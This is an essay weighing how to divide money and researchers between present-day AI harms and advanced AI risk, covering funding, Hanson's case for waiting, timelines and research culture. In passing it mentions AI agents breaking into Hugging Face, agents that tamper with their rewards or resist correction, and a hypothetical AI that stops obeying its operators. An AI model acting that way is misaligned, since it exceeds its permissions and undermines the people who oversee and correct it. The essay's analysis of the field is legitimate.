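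Some approaches to advanced AI risk are also more neglected than others. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that groups such as MIRI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, are unlikely to get much of the new money, because donors who got rich from AI may avoid funding its opponents. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her group. A funder might instead simply think the campaigns don't work. Either way, some approaches could get almost nothing even if total funding for advanced AI risk is large.

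### Whose weights, and which resources?

People disagree most about the weights. Robin Hanson, an economist, would set effort in proportion to the probability of each scenario, while other economists start from what people would pay to avoid a catastrophe. But the rule shows how closely people need to agree on the weights to reach the same conclusion. At 20/80, problem 1 should get more if its weight is more than a quarter of problem 2's. Someone who thinks present-day harms matter three times as much as advanced AI risk would therefore still want to move a little money towards advanced AI risk at 20/80, but would want to move money the other way at 50/50.

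Averaging the two sides' views doesn't settle how to divide the budget, because the result depends on what is averaged. If half the people in a room favour a 75/25 split and half favour 25/75, averaging their preferred shares gives 50/50. But suppose one side thinks extinction would be a million times worse than anything happening today, because it would also prevent all future lives. Averaging the weights people give to each harm would then assign nearly the whole budget to that side, because its weights are so much larger. Choosing between these two methods is a moral and political decision that doesn't depend on headcounts.

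The result also depends on what counts as resources already spent. With the totals from the previous section, we can work out how much weight advanced AI risk would need, compared with present-day harms, before the next person or dollar should go to it:

- For private donations, where Coefficient's money for 2026 is about ten times Humanity AI's, advanced AI risk would need more than ten times the weight.
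- For safety researchers, if the two sides have equal numbers, it would need just over equal weight.
- For everyone who works to limit harm from AI, including 40,000 trust-and-safety and compliance staff, there are about 37 people on present-day harms for each person on advanced AI risk. It would need only a thirty-seventh of the weight.

These comparisons are rough, and the one of donations leaves out smaller donors on both sides. Still, the argument from neglectedness is now weak for a private donor choosing between the two causes but strong for a society deciding what all its protective staff should do. The last comparison overstates the case for advanced AI risk, however, because a content moderator can't easily become an alignment researcher.

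### Is it still neglected?

80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. It puts Coefficient's giving in 2025 at over $400 million, somewhat more than Coefficient's own figure, perhaps because it includes other AI grants. If the weight had stayed the same since 2017, logarithmic returns would make the next dollar in 2026 worth less than a hundredth of what it was worth in 2017.

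The weight has probably changed. Someone who in 2017 put the chance of an AI catastrophe within their lifetime at one in a thousand, and now puts it at one in ten, has raised the weight a hundredfold and has about as much reason to give as before. People who say the field is no longer neglected usually compare it with its own past, while people who say it still is compare it with cancer research or climate change. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither shows whether the field has reached its share, because that also depends on the weights.

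The new fortunes from AI companies could make AI safety less neglected. In the version of Ransohoff's estimate that 80,000 Hours cites, Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year. If five per cent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $2 billion to $5 billion a year. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that the field had received less than $5 billion in total philanthropy by mid-2026.

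### Too few people to give the money away

A field's absorptive capacity is how much new money or how many new people it can use well in a given period. Dwarkesh writes in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* that nobody seems to have a concrete idea of how to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on making AI go well.

Part of the limit is the number of grantmakers, the people who find projects, investigate them and recommend which to fund. Perhaps 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide do this for AI safety. If they direct $1 billion a year, each directs about $17 million to $33 million. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually leaves that money in an account for another year. His colleague Catherine Brewer described a grant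 to two researchers who were leaving a large AI company to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thought a slower decision would probably have lost them.

Coefficient published a hiring post titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It has an interest in making the job sound important because it is trying to fill it. It is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which discloses this. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began with money from Jaan Tallinn, is also short of time to evaluate applications. Zvi (2026), who has judged applications there, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the fund expects about 30 hours from each evaluator and that more than 200 applications survived the first filter in 2026, which allows about nine minutes for each. He spent longer, sometimes several times longer in past rounds, and still felt that the process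 was breaking down.

The shortage depends on how carefully funders want to vet grants, since a funder with too few staff could make larger grants with less scrutiny. The founders of Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants, argue that this would go badly because applicants have an incentive to oversell themselves, many of the best grants are small, and it is often hard to tell how much more money an organisation could use. Part of their remedy is to pay evaluators 2 per cent of the money that donors allocate through them, and to let each evaluator ignore applications outside their own subject.

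### Money or people?

Better grantmaking helps only if there are good projects to fund, and the evidence on this conflicts. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had said by March 2025 that his team was short of grantmakers. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, reports nearly the opposite. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and found even more in 2025, when many were outgrowing what the fund could support. In 2026 he would happily have given the projects he chose far more money than the round had available.

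Favaloro was talking about technical research, while Zvi's list also includes policy and education groups, and organisations that pass grants on to others. Some of these can't easily take money from large institutions. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, from September 2026, says that billionaires have most of the obvious things covered, but that some partisan organisations and political candidates still need small donors.

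Senior people are the scarcest in technical research. Fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 new researchers in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese found in the whole field. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, so willing beginners are plentiful, but they need supervision. If one experienced researcher can supervise four beginners, 2,000 beginners need 500 supervisors, and McAleese counted only about 600 technical people of all levels. Employers respond by hiring only those who can work without much guidance. In grantmaking, too, people who can set a strategy and manage a team are harder to find than bright graduates.

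Funding can bring experienced people into AI safety from other fields. According to Astral Codex Ten, Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is starting an institute and hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 for September 2027. They will know how to do research, but many will have to learn the open problems in AI safety.

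If money and people each have logarithmic returns, the number of dollars that one extra person is worth rises in proportion to the money available per person. Coefficient's commitments to AI safety grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and headcount about doubled if it grew by 40 per cent a year. By this rough calculation, one more person would now be worth about three times as many dollars as in 2024. Both growth rates are uncertain, and commitments pay out over several years, so the true figure could be a good deal lower. Extra money still helps, particularly if it trains or recruits someone who can lead others.

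In politics, extra money might do harm. Leicht, in *The Flood*, argues that only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington can use the coming donations, and that most of them think alike about tactics. If newly rich AI employees give a lot of money to these few groups, they could provoke a backlash. He points out that the industry's conspicuous spending has already made some candidates avoid the subject of AI. Logarithmic returns can't represent this harm, because under them another dollar always helps.

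The money might also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10 per cent, though the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation have much of their wealth tied up in AI. If so, a crash could hit nearly all of the field's big donors at once.

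This makes money held outside AI more valuable than the field's current wealth suggests. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the field will have $1 billion a year and a 10 per cent chance that a crash will leave it with $200 million. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar that would keep its value in a crash is worth about 29 per cent more on average than if the field were certain to have the average of $920 million. Another of Chen's commenters replied that funding may be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI would be progressing more slowly. That seems right if the crash happens because the technology stalls. But the companies could also lose their value in a price war while their models kept improving, and then each remaining dollar would do five times as much good as before.

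## Is it too early for more than a small core of researchers?

A donor who wants to reduce the risk from advanced AI can spend the money now or save it until people know more about the systems that pose the risk. Students can likewise enter the field this year or learn something else first. The economist Robin Hanson thinks waiting is usually right and a very small group of researchers is enough in the meantime. He gave his reasons in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

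### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, treats waiting as the default for any future problem, because knowledge and resources both grow. According to him, people in later decades will know how AI systems work, who sells them and how they fit into the economy. He also argues that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. At 3 per cent a year above inflation, savings double in about 23 years, so a study done today would have to be worth twice as much as one done then to justify not waiting.

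The growth in knowledge matters more to Hanson's argument. Engineers check the design of a nuclear plant part by part, asking what would happen if a pipe burst, a strut broke, or both. They can do this for failures that have never happened, but they need a design to work from. Hanson doubts that anyone can do it well for an abstract description of a future AI. Most technologies also fail on a small scale first. Car crashes, for example, each kill only a few people, and others can learn from them. He accepts that some dangers come without such warnings, but doubts that many of AI's dangers will.

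Hanson compares early work on AI to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. Founding a field of nuclear strategy then would have been absurd. The thousand-year gap makes the example extreme, but his underlying principle is more moderate. People should start building a field roughly as long before they need it as it takes to build. If AI safety's growth over the past ten years is a guide, this principle supports starting a decade or so before the danger arrives.

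### How many people, and how much attention

Hanson wants at least some researchers at all times, because somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come for more, and only people with relevant skills can answer. He told AI Impacts that "a dozen could be fine" for that purpose. He would accept 100 if their work also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. These are offhand guesses, and he said that a precise answer would be hard to give. But the 1,100 people McAleese counted in 2025 are about 90 times the lower figure and 11 times the higher.

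Sceptics and believers in AI risk once agreed that a small group should work on the problem. Scott Alexander (2015), in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, joked that the two sides differed only in the order in which they stated their position. Both thought that a couple of bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. Yann LeCun, then the head of Facebook's AI lab and a prominent sceptic, wanted people to think about precautions and draw up guidelines, though he added that there was "quite a bit of time".

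Alexander argued that the real disagreement was about when to start preparing. Both sides could agree on having a couple of people work on the problem because sceptics thought that was about the right number, while many believers thought it was a start. The field has since grown far beyond that, and the agreement did not cover how large it should become.

Hanson is more concerned about how much attention AI risk takes from people who care about the future than about the number of researchers. He thinks that tens or hundreds of thousands of people are interested in the long-term future, and that far too many of them focus on AI risk, which they can do little about. People who take AI risk seriously are a very large share of those who think seriously about the future, even though AI risk researchers are a tiny share of humanity. He would like to see a book in which AI risk is one chapter of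 20.

He also fears a "crying wolf" effect. Space colonisation enthusiasts have said for 50 years that the time is now, and people have learned to ignore them. A hundred experts could warn about AI with the right caveats, but they can't control what 100,000 fans say. He contrasts this with computer security, where experts warn carefully and have no crowd of fans. But he says companies often ignore even those warnings because they have more immediate business concerns.

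Hanson proposes that people list the scenarios they can think of and give each one effort in proportion to its probability, with "some kicker for extremity of consequences". They should add the kicker cautiously, and only after exploring a scenario, because they can't know beforehand how extreme it is or how much they could change it. In the previous section's terms, he starts by assuming that every scenario has the same stakes and tractability. He would not give AI a large kicker, because human values have changed enormously over history and could drift just as far again. He therefore sees no guarantee that human descendants would keep our values even if AI never took over.

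In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks what the other 19 chapters would be. He thinks the two main possibilities are that technological development stops for good, or that people eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the full range of human mental work, and it becomes central to everything afterwards. Hanson's rule can't settle this, because its answer depends on how people divide up the future. AI gets a twentieth of the effort if it is one of 20 equally likely scenarios, but most of the effort if nearly all the scenarios contain it.

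### Large steps or small ones

Waiting is safe only if the danger will not arrive suddenly. Hanson asks how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving is half a per cent each year, or about 5 per cent over the next ten years. Hanson agrees that a chance this high would justify early work.

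Suppose instead that AI takes 100 small steps averaging two years each. The expected wait is still 200 years, but the quick and slow steps largely cancel out. If the length of each step varies at random in the same way as the wait for the single breakthrough, there is about a two-in-three chance that the total falls between 180 and 220 years. The chance of finishing within ten years is almost zero, and people would see AI coming decades in advance.

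Hanson expects small steps for several reasons. The most cited papers in any academic field receive only a small part of its citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. AI itself had earlier booms in which demonstrations impressed people just as much. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was a large step but comparable to others over 70 years of computing.

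In his 2022 post, Hanson adds that progress in a narrow technology is often uneven, but that the jumps average out over a category as wide as energy or transport, and "mental tasks" is a wider category still. He expects many competing suppliers to sell AI systems of similar ability, so that customers can replace any one system. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them where passengers were waiting, the firm would soon notice and switch to another system. Firms and armies already have ways to deal with managers who stop obeying the people they work for, and liability insurance could compensate bystanders who were harmed.

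The older argument for early work came from Yudkowsky, who expected one system to improve so suddenly that nobody could correct it afterwards. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, and by 2022 many AI risk researchers had also distanced themselves from the idea. Hanson asks why they still want so much work done now.

Byrnes answers that gradual progress can be dangerous too. He imagines AI improving over a decade or two while accidents get worse each year. Researchers propose many fixes, but these either fail or make the systems less useful, so people keep running the more capable versions. Some countries regulate and others don't. If making AGI safe takes five years longer than building it, steady progress and plentiful warnings will not prevent a disaster.

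He also questions the evidence for small steps. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a geometry problem that had stood for about a century, and nobody knew how close a proof was until he announced it. The Wright brothers flew before most people thought flight was near. The citation figures look the same in mathematics and engineering, where these surprises happened, so they can't rule out another one. His examples show that large steps occur, but not that they are common. His scenario of worsening accidents is the more important reply because it doesn't need any large steps.

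Byrnes also thinks some decisions can't wait. Countries could probably agree to abandon a dangerous line of research that was decades from success, but they would find it much harder once someone had posted a working version online.

How long safety research takes is therefore as important as how soon AI arrives. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of research lowers this risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take about 50 years to solve, and a society that started only ten years before superintelligence would still face a 40 per cent risk. McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain. A richer society might do the work faster, though it is unclear how far money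 can speed it up.

### Which work can wait?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord accepts part of Hanson's argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He says people are "nearsighted" about time because distant threats are hard to see clearly. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later find that another risk was more important, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

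But some kinds of work are more useful early. Changing a movement's direction helps more before people have spent years working on the wrong things, and training helps more at the start of a career than at the end. Recruitment can compound, because recruits bring in others. An extra hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, at least until the people who are easiest to persuade have joined.

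Research may also need an early start if it has many stages that each depend on the one before, because hiring more people doesn't help much with the tenth stage if nobody has finished the ninth. Ord was least sure of this effect, since examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years. If the effect is large, though, Hanson's savings could not make up for the lost time.

Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could have ten times the value. He did not measure either figure. At the time, he expected most of AI's risk to come 25 to 35 years later, based on expert surveys that gave medians of 2040 and 2050 for human-level AI. He advised favouring recruitment, training and planning for about a decade and then shifting towards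 specific research. That decade ended in 2024, so even on his original dates the shift should have begun.

### When nobody knows the deadline

Cotton-Barratt, whose formula the previous section used, applied similar reasoning to dates in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Cotton-Barratt argued that, other things being equal, people should prefer earlier work and work on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when the risks will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the later risks. For AI, Cotton-Barratt concluded that the field might be neglecting an early arrival, which was unlikely but would leave no chance to do the work afterwards.

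A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can outweigh Hanson's reasons to wait. Suppose AI becomes dangerous either in 10 years, after 10,000 person-years of safety research, or in 40 years, after 200,000. With logarithmic returns, one more person-year is worth 20 times as much in the early case.

A donor can pay for a person-year of work now or save the money and buy two person-years later. If AI arrives early, the work done now counts in full and the savings are useless. If it arrives late, suppose that the work done now is worth only a tenth as much as later work, because of the nearsightedness Ord described. The better choice then depends on the chance of an early arrival:

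| Chance that AI becomes dangerous in 10 years | Better choice | How many times as valuable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Save | 6.6 |
| 5 per cent | Save | 1.7 |
| 10 per cent | Spend now | 1.2 |
| 25 per cent | Spend now | 3.4 |
| 50 per cent | Spend now | 10 |

The break-even point is about 9 per cent, so spending now can be right even if AI will most likely arrive late. The example also suggests why Hanson could reasonably want to wait. If human-level AI is two centuries away on average, the chance of it arriving within ten years is only about 5 per cent if it takes a single sudden breakthrough, and far lower if it takes many small steps. The break-even point would be higher if ten years were too short for any research to help, and lower if work done now kept more of its value.

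More detailed models include interest rates and the growth of the field. A "patient philanthropist", who cares almost as much about the future as the present, will often do best by investing now and spending more later. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* examines the same choice when AI may be less than ten years away, and concludes that the field should probably spend more now.

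The best kind of work also depends on when advanced AI arrives. A research proposal by the Global Priorities Project favours direct safety work if human-level AI is near, and theory and capacity-building if it is distant. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. A nearer date doesn't always make work more valuable, because a longer wait lets the field gather resources and understanding before the critical period. But Forethought points out that research aimed at an early arrival builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer, so less of the effort is wasted if it comes too soon.

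### Is human-level AI still a century away?

Bergal (2019), one of Hanson's two interviewers, thought that Hanson's long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people worried about AI risk. Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several, whereas surveys of AI researchers typically gave about 50 years. He distrusted the surveys because the answers depended on how the question was asked. People gave much later dates for when most workers would lose their jobs than for when computers could do almost everything. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come in 20 years, and to project that pace forward. He added that this works only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar.

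AI models have become much more capable since early 2023. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to more than three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later revised some recent values down by up to a fifth. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest that its tasks can measure reliably.

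This rapid growth has come through a succession of models, which fits Hanson's view of many small steps but fits his estimate of how far there is to go much less well. At the recent pace of a doubling every three to four months, small steps can add up to a great deal of progress in a decade. However, the tasks are mostly software work, and a model that succeeds half the time is not yet reliable enough to do an employee's job. Hanson's own test was whether a machine could cope with all the messy details of life as an insect in a realistic environment, and METR's tasks don't measure that.

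AI companies also report that their models now do some of the work of building AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, though people still set the priorities.

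Agents did less well in an outside test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave them questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. So only parts of research seem to be speeding up, and the judgement about results that agents still lack could take a long time to automate.

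Forecasts remain far apart. In July 2026 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2032 for the first general AI system. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, assuming it does, a date of 2050. That survey set a demanding standard, requiring AI to beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A delay of a century is still possible, and an expert who gives 2100 or later a 20 per cent chance is taking it seriously, but it is a poor assumption to plan on. Anyone who accepts a median of 2032 has a probability far above the 9 per cent in the example, and someone whose median is 2050 could easily be above it too.

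### What shorter timelines change

Of all the parts of Hanson's case, his figure of a dozen researchers depends most on advanced AI being far off. The group was supposed to watch for signs that it was time to begin, and several of the signs he described have appeared. Researchers can now examine the designs of powerful systems, and those systems have gone wrong in real settings, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He expected problems to appear on a smaller scale before a catastrophe, and this one did. By the same reasoning, people should now study such failures in detail, which takes far more than a dozen researchers. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that he had no objection to strategies for making systems like today's safe, provided that such systems could reach broad human-level ability within 20 years, but he doubted that this was likely.

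The financial case for saving also weakens. Money invested for five years at 3 per cent grows by only 16 per cent, a small gain if the critical period might come before the money is spent. Keeping some money in reserve still makes sense, because the most useful projects of 2030 may not exist yet.

Our inability to see far ahead is still a good reason to wait on some questions. A researcher can test whether a current model's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan, and can repeat the test on next year's model. She can't do the same for a superintelligence, and because nobody knows how one would be designed, a detailed safety scheme could easily fit the wrong kind of system. That is a reason to begin with existing systems, though Byrnes would still want some people to work out which kinds of AI nobody should build.

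Hanson's worry about crying wolf also applies more strongly when people predict specific early dates. Byrnes found that writers on AI safety were mostly careful to say that nobody knows when AGI will come, even though many people in the field privately expected it within 10 or 20 years. Public forecasts now include dates as near as 2028. If those dates pass without AGI, the public may discount later warnings, including correct ones. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the probability that AGI will arrive early, since early arrival doesn't have to be likely to justify working now.

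## Should a few specialists do this work, or the whole AI field?

A group as small as Hanson's dozen researchers would have to be specialists. Now that a thousand or more people work on AI safety, it could remain a separate profession or become part of most AI researchers' work. The better arrangement depends on how much people must learn before they can help, and on whether the results are safe for everyone to see.

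### What specialists do better

Someone who gives a subject a tenth of her time still has to keep up with it. Suppose reading new papers and recalling where she left off take two hours a week. A hundred researchers who each give four hours a week then have 200 hours together left for research, while ten specialists working 40 hours a week have 380. If keeping up takes four hours, the specialists still have 360 hours and the part-timers have none.

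Part-time work therefore suits problems where researchers can use what they already know. A computer security expert needs little extra reading to help a company protect its models from theft, but a researcher needs to read a great deal to design debates between AI systems that know more than their judge.

Some of the work also takes rare skills. MIRI spent years on questions such as how an agent can reason reliably about a world that contains the agent itself. According to MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), the only way its staff once knew to speed up this work was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician. Such people usually learn from someone who has done similar work, and experienced supervisors are already scarce. Training many part-time beginners would take time that those supervisors could spend on research.

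Small groups also coordinate more easily. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, explains in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that he has to vet a stranger but can just message someone he knows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. People who expect human-level AI within a few years may not want to wait that long.

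Specialists also worry about dilution. AI safety has become fashionable, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. If a university required every AI group to spend a tenth of its time on safety, a group that already studied classification errors could comply by calling that work safety. The university would then report more safety work without any more people studying loss of control.

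### Keeping results private

The strictest argument for a small group is that some findings are dangerous to publish. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. AI researchers normally post their papers on a free public website as soon as they finish them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to the question of how openly to share risky work.

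Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, feared that a theory of how to aim an AI system at a chosen goal might also help people build more powerful systems. He thought a safety result might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks how large the error in a calculation could be. A result like that would be harmless to publish because it makes nothing run faster. But it might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a photograph of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind its results would be, and finding out might take years.

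Soares also thought openness was slowing his researchers down. He and several of them had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. At MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private, people reported thinking more freely. He added that half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders anyway. The physicist Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and most scientists lost little by waiting for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations.

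He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and to evaluate candidates by working with them first. Outside researchers couldn't correct its mistakes or build on its successes, and donors would have less evidence that the work deserved support. He still expected research to go faster overall.

At first the policy did not stop MIRI from growing. *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since MIRI's previous fundraiser and predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But in its update for 2020, MIRI reported limited progress in the new directions and said its research leaders were looking for better ones. By January 2024 MIRI had put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research.

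This outcome is weak evidence about whether secrecy was a mistake, since the problem was hard and the research might have failed even if MIRI had published it. But outsiders can't learn much from the failure, because they don't know in detail what MIRI tried. Another group could spend years on the same approach without knowing that it had already failed.

Shorter timelines weaken part of the argument. Soares acknowledged that if current methods were already close to human-level AI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence capability research. A finding that people can use at once, such as a reliable way to get around a model's safeguards, poses a more immediate danger. But a small group can handle such findings privately while the rest of the field publishes as usual, so some dangerous results are a poor reason to close the whole subject.

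Secrecy can also protect an employer instead of the public. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. A former OpenAI researcher said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Accounts from one or two former employees can't establish how the whole company behaves, but outsiders have no easy way to check.

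### Safety as ordinary engineering

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has compared AI with civil engineering. Civil engineers don't treat keeping bridges up as a separate field, because a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. He thinks keeping an AI system under control should likewise be part of building one well.

A practical reason to agree with him is that safety research reaches the public only through the engineers who build products. A specialist might discover a training method that makes models more honest. An engineer at an AI company then has to add it to a training run, accept any loss of speed or ability, and check that it still works after the next update. If she doesn't understand what the method is for, she may drop it the first time it causes trouble.

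But civil engineering has specialists too. Every civil engineer learns to calculate loads, and a few spend their careers on earthquakes. Bridge builders also have centuries of collapses to learn from, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Russell's comparison is a good argument for teaching every AI engineer the basics of safety, but it doesn't show that they should all do research on advanced AI risk.

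Much AI research already resembles ordinary safety engineering. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases in November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following citations from 11 influential papers, then kept 383 of the nearly 2,800 results and sorted them by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a program that learns from mislabelled pictures. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included some papers on extinction.

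Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the kind of safety work engineers do on aircraft and nuclear plants. They fear that tying the field to extinction drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field covers, and makes people who doubt predictions of extinction resist all safety measures.

Their method partly determined this result, because a search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness to noise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the databases also leave out online forums and most company reports, where specialists on advanced AI publish much of their work. The review shows that hundreds of researchers work on safety problems without having to agree about extinction, but not that better handling of mislabelled pictures would help anyone control a superintelligence.

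### Trying many approaches

Nobody knows which approach to controlling advanced AI will work, if any does. If ten specialists each try a different approach, and each has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If all ten work on the same approach, the chance is only 5 per cent. If a hundred researchers with less expertise each try a different approach, and each has a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent.

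These sums assume the approaches succeed or fail independently. People who read the same papers and trained under the same supervisors tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them might produce only a few independent attempts. Adding people helps most when they bring ideas the field doesn't already have.

A small field can crowd into one approach, as shown by the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts inside a model compute. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed it on the opinions of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability, and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that professors join in anyway because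 students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

Universities could still relieve the shortage of supervisors, since professors already know how to train researchers. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a very popular subject and that academia has no lack of students. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* suggests that many people whom the larger safety organisations are now hiring would have more impact if they started or joined groups that train others. That seems likely for someone who teaches well and would otherwise be one more junior member of a large team, but less likely for one of the few people who can lead difficult research.

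### How separate is the field now?

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how specialists on advanced AI risk become a community. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student and describe how the community influences her reading, her career and her idea of good research. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. She then takes a job building language models to reduce AI risk, and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted by other forum members.

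According to Ahmed and colleagues, several overlapping movements have merged into this community. One is effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Another is longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. The community grew in 2022 with the help of money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and survived the collapse of his company.

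We can't learn from this description of the community what fraction of safety researchers entered the field this way. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study the AI ethics community in depth, and it may have its own habits. A shared route into a field doesn't make its conclusions wrong, but it does affect how much weight we should give to agreement within the field. If a hundred people learned an argument from one book, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had worked it out alone.

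Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the safety and ethics communities are by counting who writes papers with whom. They labelled each paper by whether it contained terms from a list of safety keywords, a list of ethics keywords, or both. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Authors were less divided than papers, with 51 per cent of the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers classed as mixed, though one paper with a keyword from the other list could be enough to put someone in that group. So although Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within one community, about half of these authors have had at least some contact with the other community's subjects.

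Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration probably arises because a few people in any field write with many others. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the figure to zero in both the real and the randomised networks.

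Distances between researchers in the co-authorship network give better evidence of a real but moderate divide. Chains of at most five co-author links connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random.

None of these figures measures how separate specialists on superintelligence are from the rest of AI research, because the safety papers also cover many other topics. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, maps collaboration within AI safety. It finds that individual researchers with hybrid credentials link universities to companies. If such people carry most ideas between the two, giving more researchers experience of both might spread safety work faster than asking everyone to do a little of it.

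### Who belongs, and who pays

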